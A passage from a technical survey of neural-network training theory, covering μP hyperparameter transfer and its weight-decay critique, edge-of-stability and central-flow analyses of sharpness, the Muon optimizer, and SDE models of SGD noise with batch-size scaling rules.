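*Tensor Programs V* also states that transfer works roughly above width 256 and 5,000 training steps, with minimums for depth, batch size and text length as well. It lists weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, among the settings that should not be expected to transfer. Tuning on a small model is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a modest width while the loss keeps improving with more width. If the loss settled just as early, nobody would need the large model. The infinite-width limit guarantees that both settle eventually, but it doesn't explain why the learning rate should settle first, and the paper leaves that question open.

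Practitioners adopted μP anyway. Imbue stated that production models use it but named none. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among models whose published recipes use variants of it. The evidence for the biggest commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that Grok-2 used μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the transfer work.

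### The weight-decay challenge

The same paper contains the most serious challenge to the theory. Kosson and colleagues accept that μP helps with transfer but dispute why. They consider a layer Y = WX, where X holds a batch of inputs with C entries each, so C is the layer's width. Writing ‖·‖ for the overall size of a matrix (the square root of its summed squared entries), they define two alignments:

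update alignment = ‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖)

weight alignment = ‖W X‖ / (‖W‖ ‖X‖)

Each measures how effectively a matrix of a given size acts on the inputs. It follows that

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (update alignment / weight alignment) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

The left side is the relative change in the layer's output, which μP is supposed to hold constant across widths. Random weights have an alignment of about 1/√C, and μP assumes that the update alignment doesn't depend on C. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment should therefore be four times larger at width 2,048 than at width 128, so the relative weight updates should be four times smaller. The wider network's initial weights are also four times smaller, so its learning rate has to be 16 times smaller, which matches the Adam rule.

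Kosson and colleagues measured these quantities in LLaMA-type language models with 20 transformer blocks and widths from 128 to 2,048. Each model trained on about 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and the largest had about a billion parameters. The alignment ratio depended on width at the start, as μP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, equal changes in output require equal relative weight updates at every width, so μP's reduction for wide networks is wrong.

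They trace the failure to the batch size. When an update changes the output for one input, part of the change comes from that input and the rest is interference from the other inputs in the batch. In a network of width C, each interfering input overlaps with the first by only about 1/√C, but B of them with random signs add up to about √(B/C) times the input's own contribution. With about a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, that is a factor of 23. The update alignment then shrinks like 1/√C, as the weight alignment does, so their ratio no longer depends on width. The infinite-width theory leaves out this effect because it takes C to infinity while B stays fixed. The alignment assumption still holds early in training because the gradients of different examples point in similar directions then.

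Transfer nevertheless works, and Kosson and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. In the common version of AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from gradient updates, and the relative update settles at a size proportional to √(ηλ). With standard decay, μP divides η by 16 and leaves λ unchanged, so the wide network's relative updates eventually become four times smaller, as μP prescribes. With "independent" decay, λ rises by the same factor, so ηλ stays fixed and the relative updates become equal at all widths, which undoes μP's scaling.

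Several groups had already found by experiment that μP transfers well only with independent decay. Kosson and colleagues reproduced this. The best base learning rates, before μP's scaling, were:

| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
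| 2,048 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

If transfer succeeds, the best learning rate stays constant down the column. With standard decay, which follows μP's prescription throughout training, it rose eightfold. The formula would imply a sixteenfold rise if only the balance late in training mattered. The best losses at width 2,048 were almost identical, 2.801 with independent decay and 2.798 with standard decay, so the version that transfers badly can still produce an equally good model if it is tuned at full size.

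μP does still contribute something at the start. Compare a network with settings (η, λ) and one with (η/16, 16λ). Their relative updates eventually reach the same size, but the second network's first update is 16 times smaller. Training runs usually begin with a warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises from zero, and μP with independent decay in effect adds a second one. Kosson and colleagues checked this by removing μP's scaling and adding an explicit warmup that rises exponentially. The best rate was then 0.008 at widths 128, 512 and 2,048, although the networks tolerated high learning rates slightly less well than under μP. A longer linear warmup did not work as well. Oddly, the lowest loss at width 2,048 in this set of experiments came from a run with neither μP nor the extra warmup, at half the learning rate.

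In image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the alignment assumptions failed in the same way, but learning rates transferred less well overall and the extra warmup made little difference. The experiments also used a simplified μP that keeps the standard initial weights and scales only the learning rates, which earlier work had found to work at least as well. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several studies that similarly found that μP's transfer works mainly early in training and lasts longer only if weight decay is adjusted.

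### Replies and explanations

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, instead attributed nearly all of μP's advantage to the embedding layer's learning rate, which μP doesn't reduce as width grows. They compared μP with a version of the standard setup that divides every learning rate by the width. The two differ in four ways, and they trained language models with all 16 combinations of these differences. When they changed only the embedding layer's learning rate to match μP, the standard setup transferred about as well as μP.

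They also dispute the importance of weight decay. In their experiments, it made the loss easier to predict from smaller models but did not fix the unstable setups, and the most stable setups transferred reliably without it. The two studies conflict less than this suggests because they varied different things. Kosson and colleagues fixed the embedding rate and tested how the hidden layers should scale, while Kalra and Barkeshli used μP's rule for the hidden layers throughout and tested what else mattered. The studies still disagree about training without weight decay, where the best rate drifted fourfold in the table above. Kalra and Barkeshli trained for half as many steps and ran each configuration only once, so longer runs with repeats might settle the disagreement.

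The embedding result supports the original derivation. *Tensor Programs V* had already explained that a single learning rate, lowered to suit the hidden layers, would leave a wide model's word embeddings almost untrained. Because an embedding is a lookup, its learning-rate rule doesn't rely on the alignment assumption that fails elsewhere. However, nobody seems to have predicted the accompanying instability, and Kalra and Barkeshli find it surprising that training one layer too slowly can destabilise the others.

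Nikhil Ghosh and colleagues studied why the best learning rate settles so early, and in 2025 they proposed a condition for useful transfer. Suppose the loss at width n exceeds its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to n^(−a), and the best learning rate differs from its own limit by an amount proportional to n^(−b). Near the best learning rate, a small error raises the loss only in proportion to the error squared, or about n^(−2b). Transfer is useful if 2b is larger than a. With a = b = 0.5 and width 256, extra width could still reduce the loss by an amount of order 1/16, while the imperfect learning rate adds only an amount of order 1/256. The exponents still have to come from measurement or another theory. The condition also may not be special to μP, since Kalra and Barkeshli found that a closely related measure was favourable for the standard setup too.

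According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that the sharpness, or steepest curvature of the loss, stays consistent across widths under μP. Since sharpness limits the learning rates at which gradient descent is stable, this may explain why the best rate also stays consistent, but it doesn't explain why the sharpness does. The same paper credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across widths. In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Hayou studied a deep linear network trained by plain gradient descent on a squared error, with its first and last layers held fixed. That setting has no Adam, weight decay or trainable embeddings, so the proof can't be used to choose between the explanations above.

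### Scaling with depth

Modern networks also grow deeper, which μP's width rules don't cover. *Tensor Programs V* found by experiment that most settings carried over to deeper transformers of one common design but not to those of an older one. Even in the common design, the best size for the initial weights changed with depth.

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total, so theorists have to choose how much to shrink each contribution as the number of layers L grows. If the contributions are independent, their sum grows like √L, which suggests multiplying each by 1/√L. If they all point the same way, the multiplier has to be 1/L. Simon and colleagues explain that the signal wanders randomly from layer to layer in the 1/√L limit and changes smoothly in the 1/L limit. In 2025, Nolan Dey and colleagues compared the two in transformers and found that the trained networks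 differed qualitatively. They recommended 1/L, arguing that 1/√L leaves individual layers partly lazy. Simon and colleagues think it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

### Whether μP works for the reason given

μP passed a harder test than most theories of training. It fixed the exponents in advance, left only the base learning rate to be tuned, and worked in models far larger than those used for the tuning. For the embedding layer, the stated reason appears to be correct. For the hidden layers, it is correct for only a short time. Long runs with standard weight decay follow the theory's prescription most faithfully, and in Kosson and colleagues' experiments those are the runs where transfer failed. The version that works in practice departs from the derivation after the early phase, and experimenters found that version by trial before anyone explained it.

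LawrenceC's complaint that a little rough algebra gives the same rules also has some merit. Counting the terms in one neuron's sum is enough to derive the Adam rule above, and the successful transfers do not separately confirm the far more elaborate theory of infinite-width limits. But that theory did show which combinations of rules keep every layer learning, and a rule of thumb for the hidden layers alone would have missed the embedding layer.

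The trouble most likely comes from the order in which the theory takes its limits. The theory sends the width to infinity while holding the batch size and the number of steps fixed. A real language model trains on batches of a million tokens at widths of a few thousand, and developers usually give larger models more data. Simon and colleagues expect that a theory of hyperparameter transfer will need a limit in which the model and its data grow together.

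## Sharpness and the edge of stability

μP carries a learning rate from one width to another, but it doesn't determine how large that rate can be. The limit depends on the curvature of the loss, and attempts to explain it have produced some of the most closely tested predictions about training.

### Why steep curvature causes divergence

Take a loss with a single weight, L(x) = ½Sx², which has curvature S everywhere and its minimum at zero. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

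x(next) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every step multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1 − ηS. If S is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is negative but smaller than one in size, so the weight jumps back and forth across the valley but still settles at the bottom. If S is above 2/η, each jump is larger than the last. With η = 0.01, this threshold is 200. A curvature of 190 multiplies the weight by −0.9 at each step, which leaves 0.5% of it after 50 steps. A curvature of 210 multiplies it by −1.1 at each step, which makes it 117 times as large after 50 steps.

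In a network, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) describes the curvature in every direction. If the loss were exactly quadratic, each eigenvector of the Hessian would behave like the single weight above, and training would diverge if the curvature in even one direction exceeded 2/η. Classical theory therefore assumes that the sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, stays below 2/η.

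### What real networks do

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise of random batches. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising, apart from brief dips, which they called progressive sharpening. Once it crossed 2/η, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as they would on a quadratic, and the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured much of this behavior in 2020 from experiments with random batches.

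In a typical run from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer, which takes images as input, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. A second eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600, after which the weights oscillated along two directions at once.

The 2021 experiments included two good tests of the threshold. In one, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300. The other test used momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. On a quadratic loss, standard momentum raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, while Yurii Nesterov's variant changes it to (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η). For η = 0.01 and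 β = 0.9, these come to 380 and about 136. In the trained networks, the sharpness levelled off at the predicted value for each setting. The match is unlikely to be luck, because the formulas have no fitted parameters and the two kinds of momentum move the threshold in opposite directions.

A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability but slows training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. When VGG, an image classifier, was trained with steps close to infinitesimal, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the threshold would require a learning rate under about 0.0009.

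### The catapult effect

The quadratic calculation explains where instability begins but not why training can still succeed. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues had found a clue in 2020, when their experiments showed that gradient descent can start with a sharpness above 2/η, "catapult" into a flatter region and converge there (recounted in Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022, *Self-Stabilization*).

A network with only two weights can do this. Suppose its output is ab and the target is zero, so the loss is ½(ab)². Suppose also that training starts at a = 5 and b = 0.1 with η = 0.1, so the threshold is 20. The sharpness starts at about 25, nearly all of it from a². At first b changes sign and grows by about half at every step, and the loss climbs from 0.125 to about 8 within six steps. But each step also multiplies a by 1 − ηb², so a shrinks faster as b grows. After eleven steps the oscillation has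 almost died out, and the sharpness is about 12.7. On a true quadratic, the curvature would stay constant and the loss would grow without limit.

### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee showed that a similar feedback arises in a general loss. Suppose the weights are at w̄ + xu, where w̄ is a reference point, u is the steepest direction and x is the size of the oscillation. The loss there contains the term ½x²S(w̄), the height of a parabola with curvature S. Since S varies from place to place, this term has a gradient of its own:

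∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The term xSu drives the weights back and forth across the valley. The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which classical analyses leave out. Because ∇S points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, and gradient descent subtracts the gradient, the oscillation adds a force −½x²∇S that lowers the sharpness. This force depends on x², so it points the same way on both sides of the valley.

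Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then, approximately,

x(next) = −(1 + ηy)x

y(next) = y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² sets the strength of the restoring force. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. When it passes 2/η, y becomes positive and x grows exponentially. Once x exceeds √(2α/β), the restoring force outweighs this rise and the sharpness falls. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle repeats. Damian and colleagues point out that a smoothed version of these equations is the predator–prey model from ecology, with the oscillation as the predator and the sharpness as its prey.

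They also proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their predictions for the loss and sharpness matched measurements in repeats of the 2021 experiments. The proof allows only one direction at the edge, though. It also assumes that α is positive, so it explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η but not why it rises that far.

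### Deriving the central flow

When several directions reach the edge, their oscillations interact and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues set aside the individual oscillations and derived an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow.

With one direction at the edge, x averages to zero, so the term xSu drops out of the average gradient. The term ½x²∇S remains because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights follow

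dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The one unknown is σ². Under this equation, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = ∇S · dw/dt = η(α − ½βσ²)

At the edge the sharpness stays at 2/η, so this rate must be zero, which gives

σ² = 2α/β

This value is the square of the oscillation size at which the two forces described above balance. At this value, the extra term exactly cancels the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the stable region. The oscillation also raises the average loss above the loss at the averaged weights by ½Sσ², or σ²/η. If σ² = 0.0002 and η = 0.01, the difference is 0.02.

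When the weights oscillate along several directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three conditions determine this matrix: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise past 2/η, the weights may oscillate only along directions that have reached 2/η, and no variance may be negative.

The central flow predicts the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the average loss without any constants fitted to the training run, because α and β are computed from the network's derivatives at each moment. It does not predict the sharpness level 2/η, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues assumed based on earlier observations.

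### How well the central flow predicts training

To test these predictions, they ran each optimizer and its central flow from the same initial weights. They used six architectures, three for images and three for sequences, and two loss functions, mean squared error and cross-entropy. They derived flows for gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum), and a simplified RMSProp that uses a single step size for all the weights.

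The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow, the simpler rule, drifted away from them once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow's predicted loss curves closely followed the smoothed measurements. For the vision transformer, the central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations along each of three directions, even though the oscillations looked erratic. The evidence consists of many plots, with no overall error figure.

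When Cohen, Damian and colleagues switched off the term that lowers the sharpness in the flow for RMSProp, the weights moved into sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. By contrast, the same kind of term slows plain gradient descent.

The researchers acknowledge that the derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum. They also report that the flow is less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks with ReLU units or other non-smooth parts. Computing the flow takes so much work that they could test it only on small networks, though they expect it to hold in larger ones. The flow can help explain training runs, but using it to forecast a run takes more computation than training the network.

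Later work has filled some of these gaps. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow by a more careful expansion, including the case of several directions. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own equation, so it reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first crosses the threshold, whereas the central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. *Rod Flow* (2026) also followed gradient descent more closely than the central flow did on a toy loss with two weights. *Through the River* (2025) extends the derivation to "schedule-free" optimizers, which don't need a schedule for decaying the learning rate.

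*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) examines how training at the edge affects what a network learns. The researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and split the run into two copies when it reached the edge. One copy kept its learning rate, and they halved the other's, which took it off the edge for a while. Over the same amount of training (steps multiplied by learning rate), the copy at the edge fitted unusual images and deliberately mislabelled ones faster, but it fitted typical images and those near the boundary between the classes more slowly. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

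### Random batches

Nearly all practical training uses SGD with random batches, where the sharpness levels off below 2/η rather than reaching it. Smaller batches lead to lower levels. In 2024, Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano found that a different quantity, "batch sharpness," does settle near 2/η. It is the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches.

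Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended self-stabilisation to explain the gap. Let v be the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. The noise adds η²v to the average of x² at every step, so the oscillation can stay the same size only if the rest of the update shrinks it, which requires a sharpness below 2/η. The balance of forces still fixes the average of x² at 2α/β, so

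(1 + ηy)² (2α/β) + η²v = 2α/β

For small y, the solution is y ≈ −ηβv/(4α). If α and β don't change, doubling the batch size halves v and therefore the gap. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement for several kinds of small network on CIFAR-10. The formula has no fitted constants, but α, β and v all have to be measured. In the full-batch limit, the stochastic differential equations that many physicists use for SGD reduce to gradient flow, so they don't predict the edge of stability.

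*The Road Taken* (2026) shows that estimates of the edge of stability are systematically off if they ignore the information that some optimizers carry from one step to the next. It offers a corrected threshold, but only for full-batch training.

### Language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the idea on language models trained with AdamW. With random batches, sharpness alone doesn't determine when training becomes unstable, so they located the threshold by simulation. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and continued training at the real learning rate and at rates above and below it. If the simulation stays bounded at the real rate but diverges at a slightly higher one, training is at the edge. In one example, it stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the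 real rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

They first had to deal with another failure of the approximation. In some directions the loss curves downwards, and a quadratic that curves downwards has no minimum, so the simulation diverges at any learning rate. This negative curvature was present throughout their runs, though after the early phase it was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. They cancelled it by adding a small penalty.

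Cai and colleagues applied the test to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. They concluded that the edge of stability is "prevalent but not universal". Training often left the edge when the learning rate decayed, and after a large enough drop it didn't return. In their smallest models, training spent more time at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 than with 256. The edge tended to appear at larger batch sizes for datasets with a larger critical batch size (the size beyond which bigger batches bring little benefit), but this comparison covers only five datasets.

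Training could also continue past the edge of stability. In runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04, the actual learning rate averaged about ten times the estimated critical rate. These runs still finished, but with a worse final loss.

The study locates the threshold but does not test self-stabilisation or the central flow in a language model. Its largest model is small by current standards, although in 2026 Dayal Singh Kalra and colleagues reported similar behaviour in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with AdamW.

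### The Muon optimizer

Some developers now train language models with Muon, which replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix, so that strong and weak directions receive steps of similar size. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) examines which features of the edge of stability remain under Muon. When gradient descent runs on a one-dimensional quadratic with S = 2/η, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly reverses the step before it, and the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. Under Muon, these three properties no longer coincide.

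Chen and colleagues trained models of 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters, mostly without Muon's usual momentum. In the 130-million-parameter runs, the curvature along the steps taken stayed near the value at which a step leaves the loss unchanged on average. A separate sharpness measure, based on the steepest direction available to Muon, was much larger and approached 2/η later. Successive steps were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.048 and −0.032, compared with −1 for an exact reversal. With momentum, the median cosine was +0.712.

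The result about curvature along the steps is weaker evidence than it looks. By definition, that curvature reaches its boundary exactly when the average step leaves the loss unchanged. Chen and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that it cannot stay at least a fixed distance below the boundary forever, because the loss cannot fall without limit. A run whose loss is falling slowly will therefore be close to the boundary whatever the mechanism.

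In a more informative experiment, they doubled the learning rate partway through training a 130-million-parameter model. At first the average step raised the loss, but a thousand steps later the balance had returned. After the planned learning rate decay, the model had a lower validation loss than one trained without the increase, so a learning rate that raises the loss at first can still produce a better model.

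### Why does sharpness rise?

All of these theories assume progressive sharpening without explaining it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why it happens, and the central-flow paper still described it as "theoretically unexplained". Any explanation has to account for how sharpening varies with the data, network and training setup. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it is stronger with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches. The 2021 experiments found less of it in very wide networks and on easy tasks.

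Growth of the weights probably explains part of the rise in sharpness. For a two-layer linear network, *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) shows that the sum of the squared sizes of the two weight matrices is a good approximation of the sharpness, and that the approximation improves during training. The weights tend to shrink slightly and then grow, which matches the early dip and later rise in sharpness. The solvable networks described earlier behave similarly. A two-layer linear network that learns a single mode of strength s starts with a sharpness of about s and ends at 2s. With N layers whose weights are equal in size, the final sharpness is N s^(2−2/N). For s = 2, that is 4 with two layers and about 35 with ten, which is consistent with the effect of depth. These formulas don't give the amount of sharpening in a nonlinear network trained on real images.

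Other proposals cover narrower cases. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness rises past 2/η in a very small classifier. It rises because the outputs move closer to the decision boundary, where the loss function itself curves most. The proof requires a large learning rate and a narrow range of initial weights. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model in which uneven noise in the labels makes SGD increase the sharpness. This effect disappeared in experiments with full-batch gradient descent, so it cannot explain what Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw.

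Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested whether the optimizer causes the rise in sharpness. They trained the same network from the same initial weights with ten optimizers and a very wide range of learning rates. After they rescaled each learning rate to allow for the optimizer's momentum, the sharpness curves nearly coincided until training approached the edge of stability. The rise therefore seems to come from the network and the data. At the lowest learning rates the sharpness only fell, so Lee and Lee conclude that sharpening doesn't always happen. But every run had the same number of steps, so the runs with the lowest learning rates may not have got past the early dip in sharpness.

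Adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, is a clearer exception. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that the sharpness first rises, then oscillates and drifts downwards.

### Physics or dynamical systems?

Most of this theory belongs to dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how repeated rules and differential equations behave over time. The threshold 2/η is the stability limit of a repeated rule. Cohen, Damian and colleagues relate the central flow to the method of averaging and to systems with fast and slow parts. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reproduced the main behaviour with a simple function and found that its dynamics bifurcate, or split into distinct patterns, as those of real networks can. The derivations don't use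 temperature or entropy, or take the number of neurons to infinity.

The central flow has a close parallel in mechanics. A rigid pendulum can balance upside down if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough, because the rapid motion produces an average force on the slow motion. Pyotr Kapitza explained this in 1951 by averaging over the shaking. If the loss is treated as energy, ½Sσ² is the average energy of the oscillation across the valley, and the extra term in the central flow is the force that results when this energy varies from place to place. The parallel extends to the calculation, which predicts a variance that experimenters have measured, although the derivation doesn't need the pendulum.

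The central flow does not depend on the loss coming from a neural network. This makes it very general, but it also means that α, the rate at which gradient descent raises the sharpness, has to be measured in every run. Predicting α would take a theory of the network and its data.

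## Gradient noise treated as temperature

The central flow leaves out the noise from random batches. This noise keeps the weights jittering, much as heat keeps gas molecules moving. In 2017, several groups expressed this analogy in equations.

### From random batches to a temperature

Each training example has its own gradient. Let G = ∇L be the average of these gradients over all the data, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which measures how much they vary in each direction. The average over a random batch of B examples equals G plus noise with covariance Σ/B. Each step of SGD therefore adds noise with covariance η²Σ/B to the weights.

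To compare runs with different learning rates, it helps to measure time as the number of steps multiplied by η. One unit of time then contains 1/η steps. The variances of independent kicks add up, so over that time the noise has covariance

(1/η) × η²Σ/B = (η/B) Σ

If the steps are small, the path of the weights approximately follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which is a differential equation with a random term:

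dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^(1/2) dW

The term dW represents the random motion in Brownian motion. Physicists describe a speck of dust in water with an equation of the same form, in which dW is multiplied by √(2T) and T is the temperature. The learning rate η and batch size B enter the training equation only through the ratio η/B, which therefore acts like a temperature.

The equation has led to the claim that runs with equal η/B follow similar paths, and to a much stronger claim that training eventually samples the weights from a Boltzmann distribution. In that distribution, the probability of a given set of weights is proportional to e^(−L/T), with the loss L in place of the energy of a gas in equilibrium. The first claim could be true even if training never reaches such an equilibrium.

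### Linear scaling and its limits

A run with η = 0.1 and B = 100 has the same η/B, 0.001, as a run with η = 0.4 and B = 400. After 100,000 examples, the first has taken 1,000 steps and the second 250, but both have covered 100 units of time. The equation predicts that their weights will then be statistically alike. This is the linear scaling rule, under which the learning rate should grow by the same factor as the batch size. It lets engineers spread a large batch over many machines and finish in fewer steps.

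Engineers found the rule by experiment, and the first attempt to derive it gave the wrong answer. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that a naive analysis suggested the learning rate should grow in proportion to √B. That choice keeps the noise per step constant, but it doesn't account for the smaller number of steps in the run with the larger learning rate. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues used the SDE to correct the argument in 2017.

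Qianxiao Li, Tai and E proved that the SDE matches the average behaviour of SGD more closely as the learning rate shrinks. The proof is little help at the learning rates people use. The formal standard is also loose enough that an equation with no noise can qualify as a model of SGD, as *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) points out.

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) introduced SVAG in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* to test the equation at realistic learning rates. SVAG divides the learning rate by a number l and combines the gradients of two random batches with weights (1 + √(2l−1))/2 and (1 − √(2l−1))/2. These weights sum to 1, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares sum to l, which multiplies the noise variance by l. The noise per unit of time therefore stays the same while the steps become smaller, so the run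 is ordinary SGD at l = 1 and approaches the SDE as l grows.

SVAG is an algorithm that simulates the stochastic differential equation (SDE) used to model SGD. Its parameter l equals 1 for ordinary SGD, and larger values approximate the SDE more closely. A residual network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with batch size B = 128 and learning rate η = 0.8 had almost the same validation accuracy curve for every l from 1 to 32, so the SDE described SGD well. With B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, which keeps η/B the same, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD. In such cases SGD lost accuracy while the simulated SDE did not.

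Li and colleagues had predicted this failure. For networks with normalization layers, they showed that linear scaling must fail once the batch size exceeds roughly

C² × tr(Σ)/|G|²

where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient over all directions, and C sets how closely two runs must agree. Both tr(Σ) and |G|² can be measured in one run with a small batch. C is a fitted constant, since they used C² = 2 because it worked well across their experiments. Above this batch size, the average gradient is no longer small compared with the noise, and the steps are too large for an equation that assumes smooth motion (the weakness that also hides the edge of stability).

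The SDE also replaces the real noise with Gaussian noise. To test whether this matters, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the full gradient plus artificial Gaussian noise of matching covariance. It reached 89.3% test accuracy, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for gradient descent without noise, so the exact distribution of the noise made little difference in this setting, even though having noise did matter. Other researchers have argued that real gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large fluctuations are much more common than in a Gaussian. Li and colleagues proved that one popular test for heavy tails can give a positive result on Gaussian noise, and Malladi and colleagues regard the question as open.

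### The square-root rule for Adam

Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its typical size. Let σ be the size of the noise in a batch gradient, which shrinks like 1/√B. Malladi and colleagues consider the case in which this noise is much larger than the average gradient G. Adam then divides by about σ, and after k steps the weights have

- drifted by about kηG/σ,
- spread out with variance of about kη².

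For both to stay the same when the batch size changes, η must be proportional to 1/σ, and therefore to √B, while k must be proportional to 1/B. A batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate and a quarter of the steps.

Adam's averaging constants β₁ and β₂, which set how slowly its running averages of gradients and squared gradients decay, have to change too. If the batch grows by a factor κ, then 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ must also grow by κ. For example, β₂ = 0.999 becomes 0.996 when κ = 4. The common setting β₁ = 0.9 falls to zero at κ = 10, so large increases in batch size require a starting β₁ much closer to 1.

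Malladi and colleagues applied the full rule to image and language models. On ImageNet, test accuracy varied by at most 1.5 percentage points across batch sizes from 256 to 32,768. For two language models, perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) varied by at most 0.5 across batch sizes up to 8,192. They fitted nothing to these results, and the 128-fold range of batch sizes on ImageNet made the test demanding.

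Later results for language models are less favourable. In a 30-million-parameter model, *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that the best learning rate rose only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 32, and the gap is surprising because noise dominates most at small batch sizes. The rule for β₂ did better. The same paper recommends keeping constant the amount of data over which Adam averages squared gradients, which is almost exactly what Malladi and colleagues prescribe when β₂ is close to 1.

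*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (October 2026) compared 216 scaling rules for a language model. Each rule held a setting fixed or scaled it with √B or B, where B is the batch size. The best rule changed with the target batch size, and different rules did best on images. The square-root rule is therefore a reasonable first guess for Adam, but it can't replace tuning.

### Does training reach a Boltzmann distribution?

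If the noise has the same variance s² in every direction and at every point, the SDE leads to a Boltzmann distribution with temperature T = ηs²/(2B). The variance of real gradient noise depends on both direction and position.

To see why this matters, consider a valley with curvature h in one direction. The noise adds (η/B)s² to the variance of the weight per unit of time, while the slope removes 2h times the current variance. They balance when

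variance = ηs²/(2Bh)

average extra loss = ½h × variance = ηs²/(4B)

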